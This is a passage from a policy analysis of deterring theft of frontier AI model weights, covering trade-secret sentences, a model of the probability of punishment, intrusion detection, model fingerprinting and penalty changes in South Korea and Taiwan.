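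The punishment also came slowly, more than four years after the first upload. Ding stayed out of custody after the verdict because the judge did not consider him likely to flee. At the illustrative discount rate of 0.1 used earlier, a delay of that length reduces the weight an offender gives a prison term at the time of the theft by about a third. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

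### What other thieves of technology received

Chenguang Gong received a sentence almost four times as long for a single count. In 2023 he moved more than 3,600 files from his employer's systems to his own storage devices, over 1,800 of them after he accepted a job with a competitor. The files included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2025 a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. In *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, the Justice Department valued the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars. A secret's value can be very different from its owner's loss, but if the court had counted all of that value as loss, the guidelines would have recommended well over five years, even after credit for the plea.

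Two other cases ended in shorter terms. Klaus Pflugbeil, a businessman living in China, made more than $1.3 million from the trade secrets of an American electric vehicle company. He received 24 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Resident of China Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, and his co-defendant is still at large. Guy Galanti, a manager at an Arizona company that services semiconductor testing machines, secretly sent photographs, software and other information about a new design to the head of a competing company in Taiwan. They deleted emails and created false invoices to hide this. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that in June 2026 a judge sentenced Galanti to time served, about nine and a half months, and three years of supervised release.

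Neither the number of counts nor the use of the secret explains these differences. Ding was convicted of seven counts and Gong of one. Galanti passed his employer's design to a competitor but spent less time in prison than Gong, who still had files on his own devices. Gong's files had military uses, and prosecutors described a long pattern of taking technology from employers, which may account for much of that gap. From these cases, an engineer could reasonably predict a sentence of anywhere from several months to four years.

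Much longer sentences are possible. In 2022 a federal court in Tennessee gave Xiaorong You, a chemist who took formulas for the coatings inside drink cans, 14 years for economic espionage and other crimes. An appeals court upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentencing because it found fault with the trial judge's estimate of the loss. A few publicised cases can't establish an average sentence, and prosecutors may be more likely to publicise thefts with a foreign connection than disputes between local companies.

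The next sentence connected with a leading AI company may come from the OpenAI recording-device case, which is due for trial in January. Federal prosecutors allege that a former engineer hid the device inside toilet paper to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Even if a jury convicts him, his punishment would be only a rough guide to the punishment for copying a model, because the case is about recorded conversations.

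### The sentence a thief expects

"The penalty" for stealing weights can mean three different lengths of time. The *statutory maximum* is the longest term a court may impose, ten years for each count of theft. The *usual sentence* is what courts actually impose, which was between nine months and four years in most of the cases above. The *expected sentence* is what a would-be thief believes a court would impose after a conviction. Of the three, only the expected sentence can deter the thief, so it is the right value for *s* in the earlier formula for expected punishment, *p*(*K* + *D*(*s*)).

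Legislators directly control only the maximum sentence. Raising it would hardly change the guideline range, which depends mainly on the loss, and a judge who gives one year when the law allows ten might also give one year when the law allows twenty. The usual sentence would rise if the Sentencing Commission changed its loss table or if judges began to treat training costs as the loss. Even then, the change would deter potential thieves only if they heard about it. AI engineers probably would, since the insider traders Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied reacted to a single appeal ruling.

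An engineer who had seen only the headline figure of 175 years might have expected decades in prison. Since September 2026, that engineer can look up Ding's actual sentence. It may therefore have weakened the threat to other insiders, even though a jury convicted him on every count. The sentence also makes prison a small part of what such a thief stands to lose. If losing a career and a reputation hurts as much as five years in prison (*K* = 5), a one-year sentence makes up only about a sixth of the total at a discount rate of 0.1.

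Still, a weight thief could not count on the same treatment. Ding's lawyers could argue that nobody had used the documents and that nobody could rebuild Google's system from them. But a complete copy of a model's weights works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable computers, and the developer can point to what it spent on training. Suppose an engineer thinks that a conviction carries an 80 per cent chance of one year in prison and a 20 per cent chance of ten years, an average of 2.8 years. If the maximum were doubled to twenty years, the average would stay the same if the engineer expected judges to sentence as before, but it would rise to 4.8 years if the engineer expected the ten-year outcome to become twenty. The engineer would probably judge which to expect from the first few prison sentences under the new law.

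## How likely is a weight thief to be caught, and what would raise the odds?

The certainty of punishment for copying a model depends on four steps: the developer must notice the theft (detection), investigators must trace it to someone (attribution), police must arrest that person (custody), and a court must convict (conviction). If the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, then

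certainty = detection × attribution × custody × conviction.

### The weakest link

Nobody has measured these probabilities for weight theft. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Insider | Member of a criminal group abroad | State officer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Custody | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Conviction | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
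| **Certainty of punishment** | **27%** | **1.1%** | **0.14%** |

An insider works under the developer's own monitoring, belongs to a fairly small group with access, and probably lives where the police can make an arrest. A criminal group abroad is harder to identify, and its members may live in a country that will not extradite them. Investigators can sometimes work out which government was behind an intrusion, but its officers are rarely arrested. If foreign thieves are arrested, they are slightly more likely than insiders to be convicted, because prosecutors who have waited years for an arrest have probably built a strong case.

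The chance of punishment is the product of the probabilities of the four links, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. Even if every other link were certain, the member of the criminal group would face only a 10 per cent chance of punishment and the state officer only 1 per cent. The next table shows the chance of punishment if a government or developer could make one link certain and left the other three unchanged.

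| Link made certain | Insider | Member of a criminal group abroad | State officer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 45% | 2.7% | 0.36% |
| Attribution | 34% | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| Custody | 38% | 11% | 14% |
| Conviction | 34% | 1.2% | 0.16% |

Detection is the least likely step in punishing an insider, and the developer largely controls it. For foreign thieves the least likely step is custody, which the developer does not control at all, so even if a company noticed every theft by foreign criminals, about 97 in 100 would still go unpunished. Doubling the probability of any step doubles the overall probability of punishment, so a cheap improvement to an already likely step can still be worthwhile, but a step already at 0.9 has almost no room to improve.

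Informal sanctions such as dismissal require only the first two steps. With these values, an insider would face informal sanctions after 48 per cent of thefts and conviction after 27 per cent. Better detection raises both percentages.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best current evidence on detection concerns computer intrusions in general. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures *dwell time*, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who partly resemble insiders because they take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

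The victims discovered 52 per cent of the intrusions themselves, outsiders reported 34 per cent to them, and the attackers announced the remaining 14 per cent, as ransom gangs often do. A thief who wants to use a stolen model quietly will make no announcement. Excluding the intrusions that attackers announced, victims discovered about 60 per cent and outsiders about 40 per cent, so a developer that relies only on its own monitoring gives up a large source of warnings.

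None of these figures is a probability of detection, because Mandiant investigates only discovered intrusions. Intrusions that are never discovered have no dwell time, so the true picture must be worse than the medians suggest, though nobody knows by how much. The 60 per cent matches the illustrative value for detecting an insider only by coincidence.

Late discovery also makes the later steps in catching a thief less likely to succeed. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, and at least half of the espionage cases lasted longer than that, so the record of how the intruder got in may be gone before anyone looks for it. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average. According to Mandiant, some intruders also destroy evidence, and a victim who can't establish what the intruders took may have to assume the worst.

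In 2024 RAND argued that the size of frontier weights should make unauthorised copying easier to monitor. After interviewing 32 experts, it defined five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and five matching security levels that indicate which attackers a developer can probably keep out. These levels help developers plan defences, but they do not measure how often a developer would notice a successful theft or identify the thief.

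No leading developer appears to have published an estimate of its chance of noticing a theft. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. An unusually large flow should stand out, and the company can then block it. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and expected tighter limits to eventually make it very difficult to copy a model before anyone noticed. The security standard it adopted that month did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

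Such limits might help by giving defenders more time to find an intruder, but they are not enough alone. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and no more than 50 gigabytes a day can leave the systems that hold them. Copying the whole model would then take at least 40 days, which is much longer than the 14-day median for intrusions in general but much shorter than the 122-day median for espionage.

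### From an intrusion to a conviction

Very few reports of computer crime lead to a charge. In England and Wales, victims reported 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking, in the year to March 2025. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* records that the national fraud bureau passed 2,202 of them to police forces and that 61 cases ended in a charge, or about one for every 900 reports. The ratio is rough because some charges relate to offences from earlier years and London's figures are incomplete. The next edition, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), gives a charge rate of 9.1 per cent for ordinary theft but leaves out computer misuse while the police change their reporting system.

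Police closed 4,667 of the hacking cases during the year, and in 3,190 of them, or 68 per cent, they had not identified a suspect, even though the bureau had already screened out reports without a workable lead. In another 587 cases, police had a suspect and a victim who supported action, but not enough evidence. That is almost ten times the number of cases that led to a charge, which suggests that identifying a suspect is often much easier than proving the case.

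American figures are older and cruder. In *To Catch a Hacker*, a report from the think tank Third Way, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues compared fewer than 1,000 arrests for computer crime in 2016 with about 299,000 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre. The ratio was 0.3 per cent, or perhaps 0.05 per cent after allowing for unreported crimes. By comparison, police cleared about 18 per cent of property crimes that year. The arrests and complaints came from separate databases, and at least a third of the complaints did not involve a serious attempt to breach anything, so the ratios are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

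Both countries' rates are also per offence, and a career criminal commits many. At 0.3 per cent per offence, someone who commits a hundred offences has about a 26 per cent chance of being arrested at least once. A thief who wants a single copy of one model doesn't build up this risk. But most reported computer crime is minor and gets little police time, whereas the theft of a frontier model would occupy some of the best investigators in the country. The chance of catching a weight thief is therefore probably higher than the general rates suggest, especially if the thief is an insider on a short list of people with access.

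Whether a thief ends up in custody depends mostly on where they are and how quickly the police act. Even an insider can leave the country, as Linwei Ding was about to do when the FBI searched his house.

Conviction is the step toward punishment least likely to fail. Gramlich (2023), writing for the Pew Research Center, found that about 90 per cent of US federal defendants in the 2022 fiscal year pleaded guilty, and only 0.4 per cent were acquitted at trial. This is partly because prosecutors don't bring cases they expect to lose, so a high conviction rate doesn't mean that proof is easy to obtain. Cases without it, like the 587 in England and Wales, never reach a court.

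### Proving that a model is a copy

Some thefts may come to light only when a model appears that closely resembles the stolen one. Its owner will say that the resemblance is innocent, since two companies can train similar models on similar public text, and a distilled model will imitate the original's answers. The developer therefore needs a *fingerprint*, a measurable feature that identifies its own model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) requires a fingerprint to be robust, so that it survives later changes to the model, and unique, so that it does not appear in a model trained separately.

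The best fingerprints come from the weights themselves. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them persist in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from the same numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. Units in the same position usually match in a model and its copy, but have no particular resemblance in unrelated models.

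The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one model and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the original similarity score should look like any of the shuffled scores. If it is higher than all of 999 shuffled scores, the probability of that happening with unrelated models is one in 1,000. Statisticians call this probability a *p-value*, and a shortcut lets the researchers calculate far smaller ones without all the shuffling.

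Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 openly available models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further, by more than a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that the leaked Mistral model derives from Meta's Llama 2. They built a second test for models that someone has deliberately altered. It lacks the exact error rate of the first, but it still separated related pairs from unrelated ones.

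These tests treat a distilled model as independent because its training began from its own random numbers. A match is therefore evidence that the weights were copied, not just the model's behaviour, and that distinction could decide a criminal case. But the tests require the suspect model's weights. A developer will have them if the thief publishes the model, and a court might order a rival company to produce them, but a foreign intelligence service will not hand them over.

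If the suspect model is available only through a chat window or a paid interface, the developer can look for signs of its own training run. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the developer's training examples, then check whether it tends to be higher for examples that came later in training. Because the developer shuffled the examples at random, a model from a different training run should not show this pattern, however similar its data.

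In trials on more than 40 modified versions of open models, the method gave a p-value of at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Such low p-values help a developer check many suspects without making false accusations. A developer that tested 1,000 innocent models and accused every one with a p-value below 1 per cent would make about ten false accusations, but with a threshold of one in 100 million it would almost certainly make none. The models in these trials had between 1 and 12 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. The method also works only if the developer kept a record of the training order.

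Comparing models' answers is much less reliable than comparing their weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models can behave more like each other than like their own modified copies. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) reports a comparison on 48 modified models in which three methods with access to the weights identified the source every time, while two that used only the model's outputs succeeded in 52 and 58 per cent of cases. The tasks differed somewhat, because the output-only methods had to extract a planted secret answer. However, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes the same gap and attributes it to the randomness of outputs. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar responses alone cannot support a claim of copied weights, and that a false accusation can do legal and reputational harm.

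An accuser using a fingerprint as evidence also has to persuade a court that it owns the original model. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could register a fingerprint designed to match other people's models and then claim those models as its own. One partial safeguard is to register each model and its fingerprint with a trusted third party, which records the date. According to *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), proof of ownership typically also requires records of the training data, computer logs or even electricity bills. A large developer should have all of these, provided it keeps them.

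A perfect match proves that a company or website has a copy of the model, but not who stole it. The copy may have been sold several times since the theft, and investigators must work back from there. A fingerprint mainly adds another chance of detection. If the developer's own monitoring catches 60 per cent of insider thefts and a fingerprint exposes a fifth of the rest, detection rises from 60 to 68 per cent, and the insider's certainty of punishment from 27 to 30 per cent. The gain would be larger against thieves who publish or sell what they take, and close to zero against an organisation that uses the model only in its own offices.

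### Stopping the theft and catching the thief

A developer can spend money on preventing thefts or on catching thieves, but only catching thieves directly raises the certainty of punishment. Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015) explain the difference for police in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*. In their model, would-be offenders act on an opportunity when the risk of arrest is low enough for the likely gain. Police on patrol, whom Nagin calls sentinels, make opportunities unattractive, while investigators can only catch people who have already offended.

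The *clearance rate*, the share of crimes that police solve, is therefore a poor measure of their success, because it leaves out every crime that a would-be offender decided against. Suppose ten engineers would each like to copy a model. Five are careless and face an 80 per cent chance of being caught, and five are careful and face a 20 per cent chance. If all ten try, the company can expect to catch five, or 50 per cent. Now suppose better monitoring raises the risk for everyone, to 30 per cent for the careful engineers, and deters the careless five. The company can then expect to catch only 30 per cent of its thieves, down from 50 per cent, even though the number of thefts has halved.

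Security measures that block half of all theft attempts halve the thief's expected gain, even if the company never finds out who tried. This works even against a state officer who will never face trial. But an insider who fails can try again next month unless the company identifies them.

A single measure can both prevent theft and help catch the thief. For example, requiring two people to approve any access to the weights makes copying harder and leaves a record of who asked. If an alarm stops a transfer halfway and the log identifies the account responsible, the company protects its model and has a suspect. The Economic Espionage Act punishes attempts as well as completed thefts, so prosecutors can bring charges even if the transfer fails. This combination is especially valuable for weight theft because punishment after a successful copy repairs little of the harm.

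### What a developer can do

Access logs mainly help with attribution and conviction. A record of which account opened the weights, when and from which machine narrows the list of suspects and gives a jury firmer evidence. If good logs raised the probabilities of attribution and conviction from 0.8 to 0.9 each for the insider, the certainty of punishment would rise from 27 to 34 per cent, even with no improvement in detection. The evidence for this comes more from practice than from experiments. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) advises companies to keep logs in a central store for well over 90 days, because shorter retention has left investigators unable to reconstruct long intrusions. Storing logs costs little compared with training a model, so this advice seems easy to accept.

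A company can collect logs without reading them, as Google's long failure to notice Ding's uploads showed. Investigators may also lack methods for analysing more unusual evidence. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue the traces that an AI system leaves during its development and use, including saved copies from different stages of training, markings placed in the model, and the usage records of rented computers. They found no established way to analyse many of these traces.

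Monitoring outgoing data improves detection, and it can prevent the theft if somebody acts on the alarm in time. Raising detection from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the insider's certainty of punishment from 27 to 36 per cent. An equal increase of 0.2 for the foreign criminal group would raise its certainty of punishment only from 1.1 to 1.6 per cent, so the case for monitoring that group rests on prevention. The argument from the size of the weights is convincing, but no public test appears to have measured how often such monitoring catches a realistic attempt. An independent team could run one, and if the developer did well enough to publish the results, potential thieves would also learn how likely they were to be detected.

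Rewards for whistleblowers could help both to detect thefts and to identify the thieves, since a colleague who reports a theft usually knows who did it. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41 per cent of the cases to light, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large, and it makes sense that a reward would make people more willing to risk their careers.

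The usual reward scheme for informants would need changing for weight theft. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million. Ding's fine and restitution came to less than a quarter of that, so a similar scheme would have paid nothing to anyone who exposed him. A fixed reward would suit insider theft better, while a percentage could work against a rival company that can pay a large fine. A fixed reward might prompt someone like the intern who scanned Ding's badge for him to report the theft. It might also produce false accusations, and in an industry with many foreign engineers, a company would have to check tips carefully before acting on them.

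### What governments and other companies can do

Incident-reporting laws require a developer to tell the authorities about a theft. They don't directly improve detection, because a developer can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, but they could help investigators identify and arrest the thief by bringing them in while the evidence is fresh and the suspect is still within reach. They would remove the sort of choice OpenAI made when it didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system.

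Existing laws fit this purpose only loosely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act works through a voluntary code of practice that demands extensive cybersecurity measures. The code also commits developers of the most capable models to report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning about them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 allows 15 days, and it counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a quiet theft by a competitor would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Reports go to an AI regulator under the European code and to an emergency-management office under the Californian law. Neither office makes arrests, so the reports'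 value for deterrence depends on how quickly those offices call the police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that most management of AI risks is still voluntary.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure laws reduce harm, though not by catching anyone. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about stolen data. Identity theft fell by about 6 per cent, probably because companies improved their security to avoid embarrassment and customers took precautions. A duty to report thefts might also lead an AI developer to improve its security. But the developer might look less hard for thefts it would have to disclose, which would lower detection, so a duty to report works best alongside a duty to monitor.

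More investigators would improve the odds of attribution and, through cooperation with foreign police, of custody. Investigators are scarce. Knowles (2026), in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*, reports that fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales rose by 88 per cent in five years, while specialist police staff grew by 31 per cent. Each member of staff now has about 448 offences, against 311 in 2020. Hiring more of them might still do little about weight theft, because a stolen frontier model would get priority anyway and Nagin found little evidence that better investigation makes capture more likely for ordinary crime. A small team that understands AI systems and can read the traces Staeves and colleagues describe would probably help more than a general increase. For the criminal group abroad, even doubling the probability of attribution from 0.3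 to 0.6 would raise certainty only to 2.2 per cent unless the odds of custody also improved.

Sharing information about intrusions helps companies detect them, because an intruder one developer has found may be inside another's systems too. It can also help identify the intruder when the same tools or accounts appear in several places. In Mandiant's figures, a third of all discoveries came from outsiders, which gives this some support, although the figures don't show how many of those outsiders were competitors. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter states, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

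These rankings are expert opinion, not measurements of what sharing achieves, and only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the options. Several authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, although they don't list sharing among the proposals likely to benefit it. The Frontier Model Forum's channel already links six large developers. Its usefulness depends on how soon members report an intrusion, and a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to wait. Sharing technical signs of an attack without naming the victim would remove some of that reason and let the other five start searching their own logs the same day.

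## Would longer sentences deter a thief who can be arrested?

Prison is most likely to deter an insider who lives where the police can arrest her. Take the engineer from the earlier illustrations, whose chance of punishment, *p*, is 27 per cent. Suppose that losing her career and reputation would hurt her as much as five years in prison (*K* = 5), and that she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year (*r* = 0.1). These figures are only illustrative. The formula *p*(*K* + *D*(*s*)) gives her expected punishment in *year-equivalents*, each as bad as a year in prison that is certain and starts today.

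For a ten-year sentence, *D*(*s*) is 6.3, so her expected punishment is 0.27 × 11.3, or about 3.1. The table also gives the result if her employer raises the probability of detection from 0.6 to 0.9, which increases *p* to 0.40.

| | 1-year sentence | 10-year sentence | 20-year sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.6 (*p* = 0.27) | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Detection 0.9 (*p* = 0.40) | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

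Doubling a ten-year sentence raises the engineer's expected punishment by only 21 per cent, while better server monitoring raises it by 50 per cent. Even an endless sentence would raise it only to about 4, less than the 4.5 from better monitoring with a ten-year sentence.

But American courts do not usually impose ten-year sentences. Linwei Ding received just under one year, and going from one year to ten raises the expected punishment by 90 per cent, considerably more than the improvement in detection does. The familiar claim that severity hardly matters therefore applies to sentences that are already long. Making short sentences much longer could add a good deal of deterrence, provided that judges impose the longer terms and potential thieves expect them to.

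The formula overstates this gain somewhat, because it counts the loss of a career only after a conviction. In the earlier illustration, an employer identifies the thief after 48 per cent of thefts and can dismiss her whether or not a court convicts. If she loses her career (*K*) in all of those cases, her expected punishment is 2.7 year-equivalents with a one-year sentence and 4.1 with a ten-year one. Multiplying the sentence by ten then adds 55 per cent to her expected punishment, slightly more than the 50 per cent added by raising detection from 0.6 to 0.9.

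### Which thieves a longer sentence would move

The result depends on the thief's circumstances. The next table uses the simple formula again to show the percentage increase in expected punishment for five illustrative insiders. Better detection adds 50 per cent for all five.

| Insider | From 1 year to 10 | From 10 years to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer above (*K* = 5, *r* = 0.1) | 90% | 21% |
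| Nothing to lose but liberty (*K* = 0, *r* = 0.1) | 564% | 37% |
| More to lose (*K* = 10, *r* = 0.1) | 49% | 14% |
| Very patient (*K* = 5, *r* = 0.02) | 135% | 53% |
| Very impatient (*K* = 5, *r* = 0.3) | 39% | 2% |

Raising the sentence from ten years to twenty deters only the very patient engineer more than better detection does, and only slightly more. Raising it from one year to ten deters three of the five potential thieves more than better detection does. That increase has the largest effect on somebody with no career to protect, such as a contractor about to leave the industry, because prison is the only thing that person has to fear.

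A buyer can also lower *K*. A rival company that promises the engineer a permanent job removes much of what she would lose if she were exposed. If that cuts *K* from 5 to 1, her expected punishment under a one-year sentence is only half a year-equivalent, and a ten-year sentence nearly quadruples it. Long sentences may therefore matter more for recruited insiders than for those who act alone and hope to keep their jobs.

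Whether any of these changes stops a theft depends on the size of the bribe. Suppose the engineer would want $1 million for each year-equivalent of expected punishment. A bribe would tempt her if it exceeded $1.6 million with a one-year sentence, $3.1 million with a ten-year sentence, or $3.7 million with a twenty-year sentence. Better detection would raise the ten-year figure to $4.5 million. Longer sentences would therefore stop her from accepting $2 million, but only better detection would stop her from accepting $4 million. At $5 million, only a twenty-year sentence combined with better detection would stop her, among the options in the first table.

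That calculation assumes that she keeps the money even if a court convicts her. American courts can confiscate the proceeds of trade-secret theft, and if they always succeeded, she would keep the bribe only if she escaped punishment. Her price for risking a ten-year sentence would then be 3.1 ÷ 0.73, or about $4.2 million, which is higher than her price would be if the sentence were doubled without confiscation. Better detection would raise it further, to about $7.5 million, because a higher *p* increases her expected punishment and makes her less likely to keep the money. Confiscation therefore strengthens the case for certainty, at least against thieves whose money the courts can find.

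No realistic sentence would offset the largest bribes. Banerjee imagined a state paying more than $100 million for a model. At the engineer's price, even a certain, endless sentence would offset only $15 million of that. If the courts could confiscate the bribe, a ten-year sentence would deter her only if the chance of punishment were at least about 90 per cent. Most people would value $100 million at less than a hundred times $1 million, so the true figures are less extreme. Still, a developer facing such a buyer would do better to make the theft impossible.

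### What happened where governments raised the penalties

The United States changed its trade-secret law twice in quick succession. The first change followed the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who was sentenced to just over eight years in prison for copying source code for the bank's high-speed trading system. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 because the law covered only products made for or sold in commerce, and the bank used the system only internally. That December, Congress extended the law to secrets behind products and services that a company merely uses. This matters for unreleased AI models, which their developers use only internally. The change made conviction more likely but did not change the maximum sentence.

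The second act, signed in January 2013, did increase the severity of punishment. It raised the maximum fine for an individual convicted of economic espionage from $500,000 to $5 million, and it led the Sentencing Commission to adopt the extra offence levels for secrets that leave the country or benefit a foreign government. The maximum prison term stayed at 15 years. No study appears to have isolated either act's effect on theft, which would be hard to do because the acts came within weeks of each other. The fine is also a poor test of whether severity deters, since few engineers could pay $5 million.

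South Korea, whose chip and display makers are frequent targets of technology theft, has repeatedly raised its penalties, but for a long time its courts did not impose harsher sentences. The Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Technology Crime Acquittal Rate at 35%* reports that over five years, only 6.2 per cent of trials for leaking industrial technology ended in prison at first instance. Another 39.5 per cent ended in suspended sentences and 34.6 per cent in acquittals, compared with an acquittal rate of 3 per cent for all crimes. An academic's report blamed the courts for this leniency, since the maximum penalties were no lower than in other major countries.

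In 2024 the sentencing commission of South Korea's Supreme Court responded with tougher guidelines. Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea* gives the new standard range for taking the most sensitive technology abroad as three to seven years, and the aggravated range as five to twelve. A judge can raise the upper limit by half, so the longest recommended sentence is now 18 years. In July 2025, an amended law increased the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won (roughly $1 million) to 6.5 billion won (over $4 million).

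So far the guidelines have not visibly made prison more common. 최 (2026), in *기술유출범죄 5년새 최대…실형 27명 ‘솜방망이’*, obtained Justice Ministry figures on a wider group of technology-leak cases. The headline calls the sentences a "cotton bat", the Korean equivalent of a slap on the wrist.

| Year | Cases prosecutors handled | Defendants sent to prison at first instance |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 378 | 10% |
| 2022 | 348 | 11% |
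| 2023 | 382 | 28% |
| 2024 | 434 | 24% |
| 2025 | 533 | 19% |
| 2026 (to June) | 204 | 25% |

The largest increase came in 2023, before the new guidelines. In 2025 the courts sent 27 people to prison and gave 73 suspended sentences, about half of all outcomes. Some of those defendants probably faced charges that predated the guidelines, so the guidelines may still have an effect. The share going to prison also doesn't measure how long the sentences were. One recent sentence was fairly short. 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) reports that an appeals court gave 18 months to a former employee of the chipmaker SK hynix who took large amounts of technical material in order to move to a Chinese competitor.

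South Korea's latest increase is larger on paper. Since 13 September 2026, passing state secrets to any foreign country has carried three to 30 years in prison. The old espionage law in practice covered little except spying for North Korea. But Moon (2026), in *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft*, points out that prosecutors must prove both that the information was a state secret and that the defendant had the required link to a foreign country or similar organisation. Even technology the government has designated as nationally important does not automatically qualify as a state secret. An engineer who stole a private company's model for a private buyer could probably expect the ordinary law to apply.

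### Taiwan's long sentences

Taiwan offers a better test because its courts have imposed long terms. In 2022 its legislature created special offences for stealing "national core key technologies". Jones Day's *Taiwan's Enhanced Trade Secret Restrictions and Stricter Penalties* (2023) reports that the sentencing range rose from one to ten years to five to twelve. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the higher range applies to leaks to China, Hong Kong, Macau or hostile foreign forces, and took effect only in December 2023. Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* explains that the government first had to publish a list of the 22 technologies covered.

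The first convictions came in April 2026 and concerned TSMC, the world's largest maker of advanced chips. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left the company for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that supplies TSMC with equipment. To help his new employer win orders, he persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops and photographed the screens. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to ten years in prison and three colleagues to six, three and two. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that all four sentences became final in July, when the Supreme Court rejected the last two engineers' appeals.

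These sentences are several times longer than most of the recent American ones, for an offence that resembles weight theft by an insider. But the threat did not deter these four men. Chen Li-ming began in August 2023, a few months before the new penalties took effect, and continued for about a year and a half afterwards. The engineer who received six years stole only under the new law. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), he used an unsuspecting colleague's account between May 2024 and June 2025 to reach files he was not authorised to open.

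That is weaker evidence against severity than it may seem, since anyone the law deterred would never appear in court. The thieves also acted before anybody had been sentenced under it. If the law deters people once they see it enforced, as insider trading laws seem to, its effect should begin in 2026. Prosecutors have since charged another former TSMC manager over 21 documents and are seeking seven years. But ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) dates the alleged copying to 2023 and 2024, so this case can't test the verdicts' effect either.

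In both cases, TSMC's own investigations uncovered the copying. The company noticed abnormal access to its files and reported Chen Li-ming's group on 8 July 2025, and the last of the sentences became final less than 13 months later. A potential thief at TSMC might reasonably take more notice of that speed than of the length of the sentences, and there is no way to separate their effects in this case.

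### Why the number of cases proves so little

South Korean police detected 179 technology leaks in 2025, up from 123 in 2024, according to Bizhankook. Penalties also rose over this period, but we can't tell from these figures whether the heavier penalties deterred anyone, because we don't know how many leaks there would have been without them.

The number of recorded cases is the number of thefts multiplied by the share that the authorities discover. A 45 per cent rise in cases could mean 45 per cent more thefts with no change in detection, or 20 per cent fewer thefts if the share discovered rose by about 80 per cent. Detection probably did improve. Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025) reports that police began a 100-day crackdown as the higher fine took effect, and 최 reports that prosecution officials attribute the growing caseload to both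 more crime and a government-wide effort to investigate it.

The definition of the crime also changed. According to The Asia Business Daily, prosecutors previously had to prove that a defendant intended the technology to be used abroad, but under the 2025 law they need only prove that the defendant knew it might be. The law also extended criminal penalties to brokers. Some conduct that would not have counted in 2024 therefore counted in 2025.

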